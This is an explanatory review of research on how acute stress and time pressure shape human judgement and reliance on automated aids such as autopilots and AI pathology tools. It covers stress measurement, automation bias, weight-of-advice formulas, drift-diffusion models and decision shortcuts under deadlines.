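# How stress and time pressure affect decisions and reliance on automation in aviation and other high-stakes work

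## What do stress, time pressure, trust and reliance mean, and how are they measured?

Pilots, control-room operators and hospital staff often have to make decisions under threat or against a deadline while an automated system offers them an answer. For example, an airliner's airspeed readings may disagree just after take-off while the autopilot is still available. The pilots must work out what has failed and, in the same minute, decide whether to rely on an autopilot that may depend on the same faulty sensors.

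Psychologists have studied how stress and deadlines affect judgement. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have studied when operators follow an automated aid. An automated aid is a system that detects, advises or acts for a person who remains responsible, such as an autopilot or an AI program that analyses a tissue slide and proposes a numerical estimate to a pathologist. The two groups use many of the same terms but don't always mean the same things by them.

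### Stress, time pressure and workload

Acute stress is a short-lived bodily and mental response to a situation that a person judges threatening and hard to control. Because stress depends on this judgment, which psychologists call appraisal, the same warning light can stress one pilot and not another. The body then responds through two systems, which the review *Social modulation of decision-making* describes as the two main stress axes. One releases adrenaline and noradrenaline, and the heart speeds up within seconds. The other runs from the hypothalamus in the brain through the pituitary gland to the adrenal glands, which release cortisol, a hormone that frees stored energy.

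In *Acute Stressors and Cortisol Responses*, Dickerson and Kemeny (2004) pooled 208 laboratory studies and found that cortisol peaks 21 to 40 minutes after a stressor begins. A three-minute emergency ends well before then, so results from people tested at their cortisol peak may not apply to the first minute of a cockpit failure.

People may also experience startle and surprise in that first minute. Startle is a reflex to a sudden, intense event such as a bang, and surprise is the discovery that events do not fit their expectations. Either can occur without the other. A pilot can jump at a thunderclap she expected, or calmly notice that the fuel figures make no sense.

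Time pressure means having less time than a person would normally take to do the task well. Workload is how much of a person's mental capacity the current tasks take up. Both often arrive together with stress, and each can occur alone:

- A patient waiting for surgery is under threat, with no task to do and no clock to beat. (Even here the hormone response can be small: *Impact of stressors in a natural context on release of cortisol* (2008), a meta-analysis, reports only modest cortisol increases in people anticipating surgery.)
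- Someone racing a kitchen timer through an easy puzzle has a deadline, and nothing to fear from missing it.
- A flight dispatcher holding six route changes in mind on a calm afternoon, none of them due for an hour, has a high workload and neither of the other two.

Two experiments by Steptoe and colleagues, included in Dickerson and Kemeny's table, suggest that not every deadline is a stressor. Both ran cognitive tasks with and without time pressure. In the 1993 experiment, with 20 people per condition, cortisol rose by 0.11 standard deviations under time pressure and by 0.01 without it. In the 1996 experiment, with 66 people per condition, cortisol fell by 0.06 standard deviations in both conditions. These experiments are small, and cortisol is only one of the stress hormones.

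The same meta-analysis also shows how stress and time pressure get mixed together. Dickerson and Kemeny counted time constraints among the things that make a task uncontrollable, and tasks they classed as uncontrollable raised cortisol by 0.52 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for controllable ones. A tight deadline may become stressful when people see that they will fail whatever they do, and is probably much less stressful when they can meet it with some effort.

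Newer work on AI advice uses these terms just as loosely. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, half of them against a 10-second countdown. The paper calls this "time pressure" in some places and "time stress" in others, though the countdown is only certain to have reduced the time available. Rosbach and colleagues note that the pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases waiting, which is at least partly workload.

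Experimenters usually raise workload by adding a second task and check it with a questionnaire, most often NASA's Task Load Index. On one of the index's six scales, people rate how hurried they felt, so a high workload score can partly reflect a deadline.

### Producing stress in a laboratory, and checking that it worked

The usual tool for inducing stress is the Trier Social Stress Test, which Allen, Kennedy and colleagues describe in *The Trier Social Stress Test* (2016). Participants imagine applying for a job and get a few minutes to prepare. They then make their case on camera to a panel trained not to smile, nod or encourage them. After the speech, the panel gives them an unexpected mental arithmetic task. In *Cortisol reactivity to psychosocial stress is greater in sexual risk takers*, participants had to count down from 2038 in steps of 17 and start again after a mistake.

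The test works because participants are both judged and unable to control the outcome. Dickerson and Kemeny found that active tasks with both features raised cortisol by 0.92 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 for tasks with only judgement and 0.32 for tasks with only lack of control. Tasks with neither, such as solvable anagrams without a time limit, produced no reliable rise.

According to Allen and colleagues, the Trier test produces a two- to threefold rise in cortisol in roughly 70 to 80% of participants. That is a good rate for a laboratory procedure, but a fifth or more of the "stressed" group still lacks the hormonal response, which will tend to dilute any effect on the group's decisions. The test is also labor-intensive, because it takes one participant at a time and needs several experimenters to staff the panel (*Stress Effects on Mood, HPA Axis, and Autonomic Response*, 2014).

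The cold pressor test, in which the participant holds a hand in ice-cold water, requires fewer resources. In the socially evaluated version, one committee member watches, and the exposure lasts about three minutes. It raises cortisol, blood pressure and felt stress. But the water hurts, and Allen and colleagues note that this makes it impossible to separate psychological from physical stress.

To check that the procedure worked, experimenters compare cortisol in saliva before and after. Saliva is easy to collect; participants in *Little evidence for a role of facial mimicry* (2025) kept a swab in the mouth for two minutes. But a sample taken too early misses the peak. Cortisol also falls naturally through the morning, so in Dickerson and Kemeny's data, studies run before noon found an average rise of only 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.46 for afternoon studies.

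Experimenters also ask people how they feel, for example with the state scale of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, on which people rate how tense or calm they are right now. The review *Coping with Stress in Athletes* reports that only about a quarter of Trier-test studies found a significant correlation between cortisol and perceived stress. So a study that raised anxiety ratings and one that raised cortisol may not have put people in the same state, even if both report it as stress.

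### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. The agent can be a colleague or a machine. Reliance is the act of following an aid's output or leaving the task to it.

Lee and See base the link between trust and reliance on an older social psychology model by Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances matter a great deal under pressure. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. An observer would see low reliance and might wrongly infer low trust. An overloaded operator may also hand a task to an aid she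 half distrusts because she has no attention left to do it herself. Self-confidence, a person's belief that she can do the task without the aid, also affects whether she relies on it.

So researchers need to measure trust and reliance separately, trust with questionnaires and reliance by recording what people do. If they record only behaviour and find that it changed under a deadline, they still don't know whether trust changed.

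Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the standard terms for the ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. In Lee and See's example, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse is under-reliance, or neglecting an aid that would have helped. Lee and See's example is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

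Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace many of them to designers who ignored how rare the fault is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fault occurs on 10 flights in 10,000, and an alarm detects every fault but also goes off on 1% of the flights without one. That gives 10 true alarms and about 100 false ones. A crew that learns to ignore this alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven, but will also ignore it when the fault is real.

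Trust is calibrated when it matches how capable the aid is. Lee and See call trust that is too high overtrust and trust that is too low distrust. They add that trust should have resolution, meaning that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust. It should also have specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions of the aid and follows changes in the aid's capability from moment to moment. A pilot's trust in the autopilot can be right on average over a year and still be badly miscalibrated in the minute when the airspeed sensors ice up.

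A trusting disposition is a poor guide to how people rely on automation. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. If trusting people simply stopped checking the automation, one would expect the high scorers to detect fewer failures.

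### Automation bias, weight of advice and sensitivity

Automation bias is accepting an automated aid's wrong output, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. The first is a commission error, such as when a doctor prescribes the dose the software suggests although the patient's chart rules it out. The second is an omission error, such as when a pharmacist overlooks a dangerous drug combination because the checking program gave no warning. An experiment that only shows people wrong advice can detect commission errors but not omission errors.

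For answers on a numerical scale, researchers often measure reliance as the weight of advice. A person gives a first estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final answer:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Someone who first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and gives a final answer of 50 has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the advice, which gives a value of 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues cite Soll and Larrick (2009) for a typical value of about 0.3.

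The formula has awkward corners. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It goes negative when someone moves away from the advice and above 1 when she overshoots it, and many researchers simply clip such values to the range from 0 to 1. Rosbach and colleagues use a normalised version that always stays in that range:

|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The normalised formula can make a move away from the advice look like mild reliance on it. If the first estimate is again 40 and the advice is 60, but the final answer is 30, the plain formula gives −0.5, while the normalised one gives 10/40, or 0.25. The pathologists made their two estimates at least two weeks apart, so some of the measured change may also be ordinary inconsistency between viewings.

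For yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting a weapon in a scanned bag, the useful measure is sensitivity: how well a person or a team tells real targets from non-targets, apart from any leaning towards yes or no. It takes two numbers to see it. A hit is a "yes" when the target is there, and a false alarm is a "yes" when it isn't. Here are three invented screeners who each check 50 bags with a weapon and 50 without:

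| Screener | Hits (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 1.7 |
| B | 45 | 17 | 1.7 |
| C | 45 | 5 | 2.6 |

B finds more weapons than A only because B says yes more readily, whereas C is better than both at telling bags with weapons from bags without. The index d′ measures this ability by subtracting the standard score of the false-alarm rate from that of the hit rate. It can also be calculated for a person and an aid together by treating their joint answer as that of a single screener. If a screener starts obeying an alarm that goes off too easily, hits and false alarms both rise, so reporting only the hits would make performance appear to have improved.

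### Why more reliance is not in itself an error

Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time when unhurried but only 60% of the time under a deadline, while the aid is right 75% of the time. If she can't tell which cases the aid gets wrong, she should use her own judgement when she has time and follow the aid when she doesn't, so her reliance on the aid should rise under time pressure.

The same holds for numerical estimates. If the person's errors and the aid's errors are independent and neither leans high or low, the weight of advice that makes the final answer most accurate is

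best weight = s² / (s² + a²)

where s² is the variance of the person's errors and a² the variance of the aid's. When the two are equally good the best weight is 0.5, well above the 0.3 that people typically give. If hurrying doubles the variance of the person's errors, it rises to two-thirds. An experimenter who sees the weight of advice go from 0.5 to 0.6 under a deadline, and reports growing automation bias, could be looking at people who are still not relying on the aid enough.

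Judging whether reliance on advice helped requires looking at the results, and different measures can give opposite answers. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the experts' average error in estimating the percentage of tumour cells fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points when they had AI advice and no countdown, though some of that may be practice, since the AI round always came second. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. Across all 560 AI-assisted estimates, with and without the countdown, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times. They went from wrong to right in 29 of those cases and from right to wrong in 38. For a laboratory deciding whether a sample holds enough tumour to sequence, those switches matter more than the better average.

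## How does acute stress change the way people decide?

How much a person should rely on an aid depends on how good her own judgement is at that moment, so it matters how acute stress affects unaided judgement. Psychologists usually explain its effects by starting with the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead that supports planning and self-control. On this account, stress hormones disrupt the prefrontal cortex, so she can hold less information in mind and finds it harder to change her approach. Her attention goes to whatever seems threatening or central. With less capacity to compare options, she falls back on habit and the first answer that comes to mind.

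The evidence for these steps is fairly good for working memory but weak for habit, and some of the most careful experiments found that stressed people made much the same choices as unstressed people.

### Stress hormones and the prefrontal cortex

Mulay, Doehring and colleagues (2025), in *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, scanned the brains of 40 adults during and just after a mental subtraction task. In the stressful version, the computer kept the time limit below each person's average response time, showed a running indicator of their performance and gave harsh feedback. Immediately afterwards, participants chose repeatedly between a sure sum and a gamble with the same expected value (for example, a sure €2 has the same expected value as a 50% chance of €4).

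The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in cognitive control, was more active during the stressful arithmetic than during an easier version. But during the choices that followed, it was less active after the stressful arithmetic than after the easier version. Mulay and colleagues had predicted more activity during choices made after stress, because they expected deciding to take more mental effort. People picked the gamble 37.1% of the time after the stressful arithmetic and 40.9% of the time after the easier version.

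So the prefrontal cortex did not simply switch off under stress. The dip afterwards fits the standard account, but the stressful arithmetic was also harder and more rushed, so mental fatigue is another possible cause. The gambles were worth as much on average as the guaranteed amounts, so people who gambled less did not make worse decisions.

Cortisol probably doesn't cause the disruption alone. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 experiments on stress and compared them with experiments in which people took cortisol as a drug. Executive functions are the mental processes that let people plan and pursue goals instead of acting on impulse. Stress lowered scores on tests of these functions by 0.15 standard deviations overall. Cortisol as a drug had no reliable overall effect (0.03), although even a fairly small dose raises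 cortisol four to five times as much as a typical stressor does. Impairments were also not reliably larger in the stress experiments with larger cortisol responses. Shields and colleagues suggest that other parts of the stress response contribute, such as noradrenaline and the inflammatory proteins that the immune system releases.

### Working memory, flexibility and attention

In the 51 experiments, which included 2,486 people, the effect of stress varied by mental ability. The table gives each effect as the difference between stressed and unstressed groups, in standard deviations. The last column shows where the average stressed person would rank among unstressed people, assuming scores are normally distributed.

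| Ability | What a test of it asks people to do | Effect of stress | Percentile among unstressed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Say whether each letter matches the one heard a set number of letters ago | −0.20 | 42nd |
| Cognitive flexibility | Sort cards by a rule that changes without warning | −0.30 | 38th |
| Cognitive inhibition | Attend to relevant information and ignore the rest | −0.21 | 42nd |
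| Response inhibition | Hold back a practised response when a stop signal appears | +0.30 | 62nd |

The working-memory result is the most secure, because it rests on 34 experiments. The effect depends heavily on how much people have to remember. Stress lowered scores by 0.30 standard deviations on demanding tests and by 0.05 on easier ones, which is indistinguishable from zero. For demanding tests in the best-controlled experiments, Shields and colleagues estimate a drop of 0.52, which would put the average stressed person at about the 30th percentile of unstressed people. Stress may therefore impair a nurse who is keeping track of four patients' drugs much more than one who has a single dose to remember.

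The average effect of stress on cognitive flexibility is larger, but the evidence is much more limited, with only six experiments and 280 people in total. Later findings are mixed. *Acute Stress Attenuates Cognitive Flexibility in Males Only* (2018) reports impairment only in males, while *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* (2023) reports a short-lived improvement in task-switching, a common measure of flexibility.

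Shields and colleagues found that stressed people were worse at working memory and at ignoring distractions, and better only at stopping an action they had started or were about to make. The result on distractions doesn't fit the leading theory very well. That theory is that stress moves limited mental resources towards the source of the stress, which should make people worse at working memory but better at ignoring distractions. Shields and colleagues conclude that stressed people react more to whatever stands out, while keeping tighter control over what they do. Someone in that state might stare at a flashing light that has nothing to do with the problem, rather than concentrate on the problem and miss everything else.

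This conclusion depends on sorting the tests correctly by the ability they measure. Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argues that Shields and colleagues put many of them in the wrong group. For example, they counted repeating a list of items in order as a test of inhibition, while Dang counts it as a test of working memory. Shields (2017), in *Response*, defends the sorting as based on earlier research. The improvement in response inhibition is uncertain either way, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02, which is close to zero, to 0.57.

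### From deliberation to intuition and habit

In *Exogenous cortisol causes a shift from deliberative to intuitive thinking*, Margittai, Nave and colleagues (2016) tested the last step directly. They gave healthy men a placebo, cortisol, a drug called yohimbine that stimulates the noradrenaline system, or both drugs. The men then took the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one well-known puzzle of this kind, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is when it covered half the lake. Many people answer 24 days, but the right answer is 47.

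Cortisol lowered the men's scores by making them give more of the tempting wrong answers. This is good evidence that cortisol can push people towards intuition, though the men took a pill and were not under threat, and the dose may have raised their cortisol far more than a job interview would. Since yohimbine had no effect, the shift that Margittai and colleagues found may depend on cortisol, the slower of the two hormones. If so, it may arrive after many emergencies are over.

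The evidence on habit is weaker. Psychologists test for habit by making a reward worthless, for instance by letting someone eat as much of a food as she wants, and then seeing whether she keeps working for more. Shields (2016) cites Schwabe and Wolf's 2011 finding that acute stress makes people act more from habit and less towards their goals. But *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) cites a more recent replication that found no increase in habitual behaviour after stress.

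### Experiments on risk and patience

A 2016 meta-analysis by Starcke and Brand found that stress significantly affected decisions under uncertainty only in tasks where seeking rewards and taking risks is a losing strategy, according to *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* (2017). This seemed to support part of the expectation that stress, if it weakens deliberation, leads people to take foolish risks and grab immediate rewards.

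*Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* (Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the most careful tests. Its 120 participants came in on two days, and each day they held an arm in either ice water or lukewarm water for three minutes. Thirty people had the ice water on both days, 30 never had it, and 60 had it on one day only. After a short rest, participants made 150 choices between a coin-flip gamble and a guaranteed amount, with some of the outcomes paid in real money.

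Earlier experimenters had mostly just counted how often people gambled. That count mixes together several things, such as dislike of risk, dislike of losses and plain inconsistency. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues separated them with a model:

value of winning x = x^ρ

value of losing x = −λ · x^ρ

chance of gambling = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ · (value of gamble − value of guaranteed amount)))

Each outcome of the gamble counts for half its value because the odds are even. ρ describes the person's attitude to risk, λ is how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain, and μ is how consistently she picks the option she values more.

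Stress changed none of the three parameters. The average λ was 2.22 without stress and 2.19 with it, and ρ stayed at 0.92. A person with these values would accept a coin flip that could lose her $10 if she could win at least about $24 without stress, or about $23 with it. The experiment could detect changes of a realistic size, because λ rose to 2.57 on the second day whether or not people had been in the ice water. That increase would raise the required win to about $28.

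Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, reached the same result with a different stressor. They registered their hypotheses in advance, put some of their 194 participants through a group version of the Trier test, and found no overall change in attitude to risk. They had expected stressed people to seek more risk.

Patience has a similar record. Researchers measure it by asking people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, and they usually describe the choices with this formula:

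present value = A / (1 + k · D)

A is the later amount, D the delay and k how steeply the person discounts the future. If k is 0.5 per month, €40 in two months is worth €20 now. A 2014 meta-analysis had linked stress to a stronger preference for immediate rewards, but many of its studies measured stress with questionnaires about people's lives. Forbes and colleagues included only experiments that induced acute stress. Across 11 of these, they found no reliable effect (−0.18 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.57 to 0.20). The interval is wide enough to include a modest effect, but the result doesn't support the idea that acute stress reliably makes people impatient with money.

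### Why the findings disagree

The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues told participants the exact odds and amounts and asked what they preferred, a task that requires little working memory and has no correct answer. In *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (2025), Doroc, Yadav and Murawski used problems whose answers they could score objectively. They tested 42 university students, each both under stress and in a control condition, and found that stress made their decisions worse.

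In *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2024), 57 men each played 250 rounds of a task, choosing between two imaginary systems for producing oxygen. System B always gave 500 units more than system A on the current round, but each choice of A raised the output of both systems by 100 units for the next ten rounds. Someone who always chose A would end up with 1,400 units a round, and someone who always chose B with 900. The experimenters explained none of this, so the men had to discover the value of patience for themselves. Men stressed by holding a hand in ice water and singing aloud while someone watched chose A less often than unstressed men. In a separate betting task, the stressed men also adjusted their bets less to the odds.

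This would fit with what Forbes and colleagues found, since they left out experiments in which people had to learn the delays from experience. Stress may impair people's ability to work out which option serves their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. But this is a pattern across different experiments, and there are exceptions. Shields and colleagues cite another 2016 experiment, from their own group, in which stress improved decision-making.

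Inconsistent choices could also produce misleading results. Suppose a woman prefers the gamble in 8 out of 10 choices but mistakenly picks the option she doesn't prefer a fifth of the time. She will gamble about 6.8 times out of 10 and look more cautious than she is. A man who prefers the gamble in only 2 out of 10 choices and errs at the same rate will gamble about 3.2 times and look bolder than he is. If stress only made people more error-prone, experimenters could conclude that it makes people cautious or reckless, depending on which gambles the experiment offered. Parslow and Rose found that only 2 of 16 earlier studies had acknowledged this problem. But Sokol-Hessner and colleagues measured consistency and found that stress left it unchanged, so errors can't be the whole explanation.

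Researchers often use timing to explain how stress affects risk-taking, because adrenaline, noradrenaline and cortisol rise and fall at different speeds. In a 2013 experiment by Pabst and colleagues with 40 people, stress made people more cautious 5 and 18 minutes later and more willing to take risks 28 minutes later. Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues (2016), in *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk*, tested 26 men two hours after the Trier test and again found more caution, but only for gains and only when the gamble and the sure sum had equal expected value. These results could reflect a real rise and fall in risk-taking. But another experiment in Parslow and Rose's list, with 352 people, found more risk-taking directly after stress, when Pabst and colleagues had found less. Starcke and Brand also found no statistically significant effect of timing across studies.

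The results still conflict when we look only at people whose cortisol rose. Two of the experiments that Parslow and Rose list used the group Trier test followed by lotteries. People with a cortisol response took more risks for gains in the experiment with 75 people, but men with a cortisol response took fewer in the one with 146.

The evidence on sex differences is no clearer. Shields and colleagues found larger working-memory impairments in samples with more men, but the difference disappeared once they accounted for how well each study was controlled. Careful experimenters often recruit only men because the menstrual cycle and hormonal contraceptives alter the cortisol response. Men therefore look more vulnerable because they are overrepresented in well-controlled studies. Parslow and Rose found signs that stress made women slightly more cautious, but only in an unplanned analysis. Forbes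 and colleagues found no sex difference in patience.

Small samples make all of these patterns hard to trust. If the true effects are about as large as those on working memory and attention, most experiments are too small to detect them. Shields and colleagues calculate that an experiment would need 688 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect on cognitive inhibition. Even Parslow and Rose's experiment, with 194 people, would detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations only about 30% of the time if its groups were equal in size. In smaller studies, an effect of that size reaches statistical significance only when chance makes it look larger, and a researcher who checks men and women separately, gains and losses, and several time points has many chances to get such a result.

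### Does a moderate amount of stress help?

According to the Yerkes–Dodson law, a popular account, performance improves with arousal up to a point and then declines. The law takes its name from a 1908 experiment on mice that learned under electric shocks of different strengths. Applied to decisions, it suggests that a calm surgeon would operate better under a little more pressure and a panicking one under less.

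Shields and colleagues provide a partial test by scoring the severity of each stressor from 0, for something like a stressful film, to 4, for ordeals such as 90 minutes of induced hypothermia or an hour as a mock prisoner of war. With each step up the scale, working memory worsened by a further 0.13 standard deviations, which matches the falling side of the curve. Stress also harms performance on demanding memory tests more than on easy ones, which matches a common version of the law, in which hard tasks suffer at lower levels of arousal.

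These data do not test the rising side of the curve. Shields and colleagues fitted a straight line, which cannot show a peak, and they deliberately left out experiments that raised arousal without causing stress. A drowsy night-shift worker may well decide better after something wakes her up, but that benefit would come from arousal. It doesn't follow that a threat she feels unable to control would also help her.

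A single curve also can't explain why stress worsens working memory but improves response inhibition. Supporters of the law can draw a separate curve for each ability, but unless they say in advance where each peak lies, they can explain any result by placing people to the left of the peak when performance improves and to the right when it declines. A proper test would have people do the same task at three or more levels of stress. Until such tests give consistent results, it is safer to conclude that severe stress harms working memory more than mild stress does, and that nobody should add stress to a workplace in the hope of better decisions.

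### What carries over to trained workers

Most participants in these experiments were young, many were students, and the task was new to them. The stressor also usually had nothing to do with the task. A student who has just given a humiliating speech gains nothing by thinking about it while she chooses between lotteries. A paramedic's stress, by contrast, comes largely from her patient, so if stress draws her attention to its source, it may draw it to what she should be attending to anyway. It could still make her miss something important elsewhere, such as a colleague's warning or a second injury.

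How well people decide when they fall back on habit depends on their training. A student who stops deliberating over an unfamiliar puzzle will probably get it wrong, but a paramedic who stops deliberating during a cardiac arrest may do what she has practised hundreds of times, which is usually right. She is more likely to make a mistake when the patient's condition looks like a familiar one but is actually different.

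*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by LeBlanc and colleagues (2012) in which paramedics handled a simulated cardiac emergency under high stress. The paramedics still carried out the well-rehearsed actions on a checklist, but their overall performance ratings fell, they communicated less well, and they remembered less about the case afterwards. Assessing them by the checklist alone would have missed these effects.

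Poor recall matters in this work because paramedics have to tell the hospital what they saw and did. A doctor who receives an incomplete account may make a worse decision, even if she is not under stress herself. It is less clear how much of the decline came from stress itself, because a more stressful scenario often contains more noise, more people and more to do, which also raise workload.

Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 emergency clinicians in the United States, whose accounts resemble the simulation results. The clinicians described tunnel vision and spoke of "falling to the level of training". Interviews can't show how often this happens or how much it harms patients, but they suggest that clinicians also experience it outside the simulator.

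Workers may also differ in how they judge the same emergency. Hou and colleagues draw on LeBlanc's work to distinguish a challenge, which a clinician believes she has the resources to handle, from a threat, which she believes she doesn't. A challenge can sharpen attention and movement, while a threat tends to impair working memory, recall and the overall organisation of the task. If that is right, training protects people partly by making more emergencies feel manageable. It would also mean that an experienced paramedic may be as vulnerable as a student when she meets a case she doesn't know how to treat.

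## How does time pressure change decisions, and do experts suffer less?

A deadline can make a decision worse even when nobody feels threatened, because it limits how much information a person can take in before answering. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes it in insects, rodents and primates.

### Trading accuracy for speed

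The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, which covers quick choices between two answers, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. In the model, a person keeps a running total of noisy evidence and answers when the total reaches one of two boundaries. Over a very short time dt, the total changes by

change in total = v · dt + s · dW

The drift v is how strongly the evidence favours the right answer, s is the amount of noise, and dW is a random step. The boundary for the right answer lies at +a and the one for the wrong answer at −a, so a cautious person has a larger a. If she starts at zero, with no leaning either way, then

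accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av/s²)

On the standard account, the drift-diffusion model, people under time pressure lower a, the amount of net evidence they require before choosing. If the average rate at which evidence accumulates (v) and the noise in it (s) are both 1, cutting a from 1.5 to 0.5 reduces mean decision time from about 1.36 to 0.23 units, making decisions almost six times as fast. Accuracy falls from about 95% to 73%, which means more than five times as many errors.

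In an experiment reported in *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset* (2014), 13 people judged moving dots. They were right 98% of the time when told to be accurate and 90% when told to be fast. They answered about a tenth of a second sooner when hurrying. The paper argues that people also adjust when they start accumulating evidence, so requiring less evidence before answering may not fully explain the trade-off.

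The model can also be used for a first estimate of whether experts suffer less. *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning* (Zhang and Rowe, 2014) describes the standard view that practice raises the drift, v. Suppose practice doubles v to 2. The same cut in a then lowers the expert's accuracy from 99.8% to 88%, a loss of 12 percentage points, compared with 22 for the novice. But the expert's error rate grows by a much larger factor, from about 1 in 400 decisions to 1 in 8, while the novice's rises from 1 in 21 to about 1 in 4.

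Lowering the boundary can be sensible when the wait between decisions is short. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) measures success by the reward rate, which is accuracy divided by the total time per decision, including any wait before the next one. With a wait of 1 unit, the hasty novice gets 0.59 right answers per unit of time and the careful one gets 0.40. With a wait of 5 units, the careful novice does slightly better, with 0.150 against 0.140. This measure counts an error only as a missed reward, which is reasonable for judging moving dots but not for choosing drug doses, where an error can also harm a patient.

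These formulas leave out the time it takes to see the dots and press a button. They also leave out variation from one trial to the next, which *Knowing When to Move* (2026) lists among the features of the full model. A bigger gap for work in hospitals and control rooms is that the model starts with two possible answers and a steady stream of evidence, while a doctor has to think of the possible diagnoses and decide which tests to order. *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making* (2026) calls for models that also include the simplifying rules people use in complex situations.

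### When a simple rule beats an unfinished thorough one

In richer choices, people can save time by working faster, by examining less of the information, or by switching to a simpler rule. (Accepting an automated aid's answer could be another shortcut.)

Suppose an ambulance dispatcher has to choose among eight hospitals that differ in travel time, free beds, specialist staff and so on. A thorough rule, which psychologists call weighted additive, scores every hospital on every factor, multiplies each score by the factor's importance and picks the highest total. Simpler rules skip some of this work:

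- The equal-weight rule adds up the scores and ignores how important each factor is.
- The lexicographic rule picks the hospital that is best on the most important factor.
- Elimination by aspects strikes out every hospital that falls below a minimum on the most important factor, then does the same with the next factor, until one hospital is left.

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) ran these and six other rules, including random choice, on thousands of computer-generated problems. They counted each small operation, such as reading a value or adding two numbers, as one step. The thorough rule needed 160 steps on average. They then limited the number of steps, to as few as 50. If the thorough rule ran out of steps, it picked the best option it had scored so far.

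The table shows their results for problems in which one option could be worse than another on every factor. A score of 1 means always finding the option with the highest weighted total, and 0 means doing no better than chance.

| Rule | Unequal importance, no limit | Unequal importance, 50 steps | Similar importance, no limit | Similar importance, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
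| Equal weight | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Lexicographic | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The thorough rule does badly under the tightest limit because it scores each option fully before starting the next. With eight hospitals and eight factors, it needs about 400 steps, so 50 steps are enough to score roughly one hospital. A dispatcher who stopped there would send the patient to the first hospital on her list. In the same 50 steps, elimination by aspects has usually checked many of the hospitals on the most important factor.

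The advantage of shortcuts over the thorough rule depends on how short time is. When the factors differed a lot in importance, the lexicographic rule scored 0.90 with 100 steps, compared with 0.80 for the thorough rule. With 150 steps, the two scored about the same. The best shortcut also depends on the problem. When the factors mattered about equally, relying on a single one ignored too much information, and equal weights worked best. So a hurried person has to recognise that she will not finish a thorough comparison, and then choose a shortcut that suits the problem.

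### What people do when the clock is running

Payne and colleagues then tested whether people adapt in this way, in experiments published in 1988. Sixteen students each made 40 choices among four gambles, half with no time limit and half with a limit of 15 seconds. In pilot tests, people with no limit had taken about 50 seconds per choice. Students moved the mouse over boxes on a computer screen to reveal the probabilities and payoffs, so the computer could record what they looked at, for how long and in what order. At the end, the experimenters played one of each student's chosen gambles for real money.

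Under the 15-second limit, the students spent 0.49 seconds on each item instead of 0.67. They opened boxes about 17 times per choice instead of 35, and spent slightly more of their time on the most likely outcome (40% instead of 37%).

The evidence that the students switched rules is weaker. Someone using a lexicographic rule compares all the gambles on one outcome, while someone using a thorough rule tends to examine one gamble at a time. The students moved a little towards comparing across gambles, but the change just missed statistical significance. The analysis also treated the 640 choices, rather than the 16 students, as its observations, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

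Ten other students, who had 25 seconds, also sped up and opened fewer boxes, but they showed no sign of changing their rule, and their overall accuracy did not reliably fall. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then become more selective, and change their rule only when those two adjustments are not enough. This order is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two small groups.

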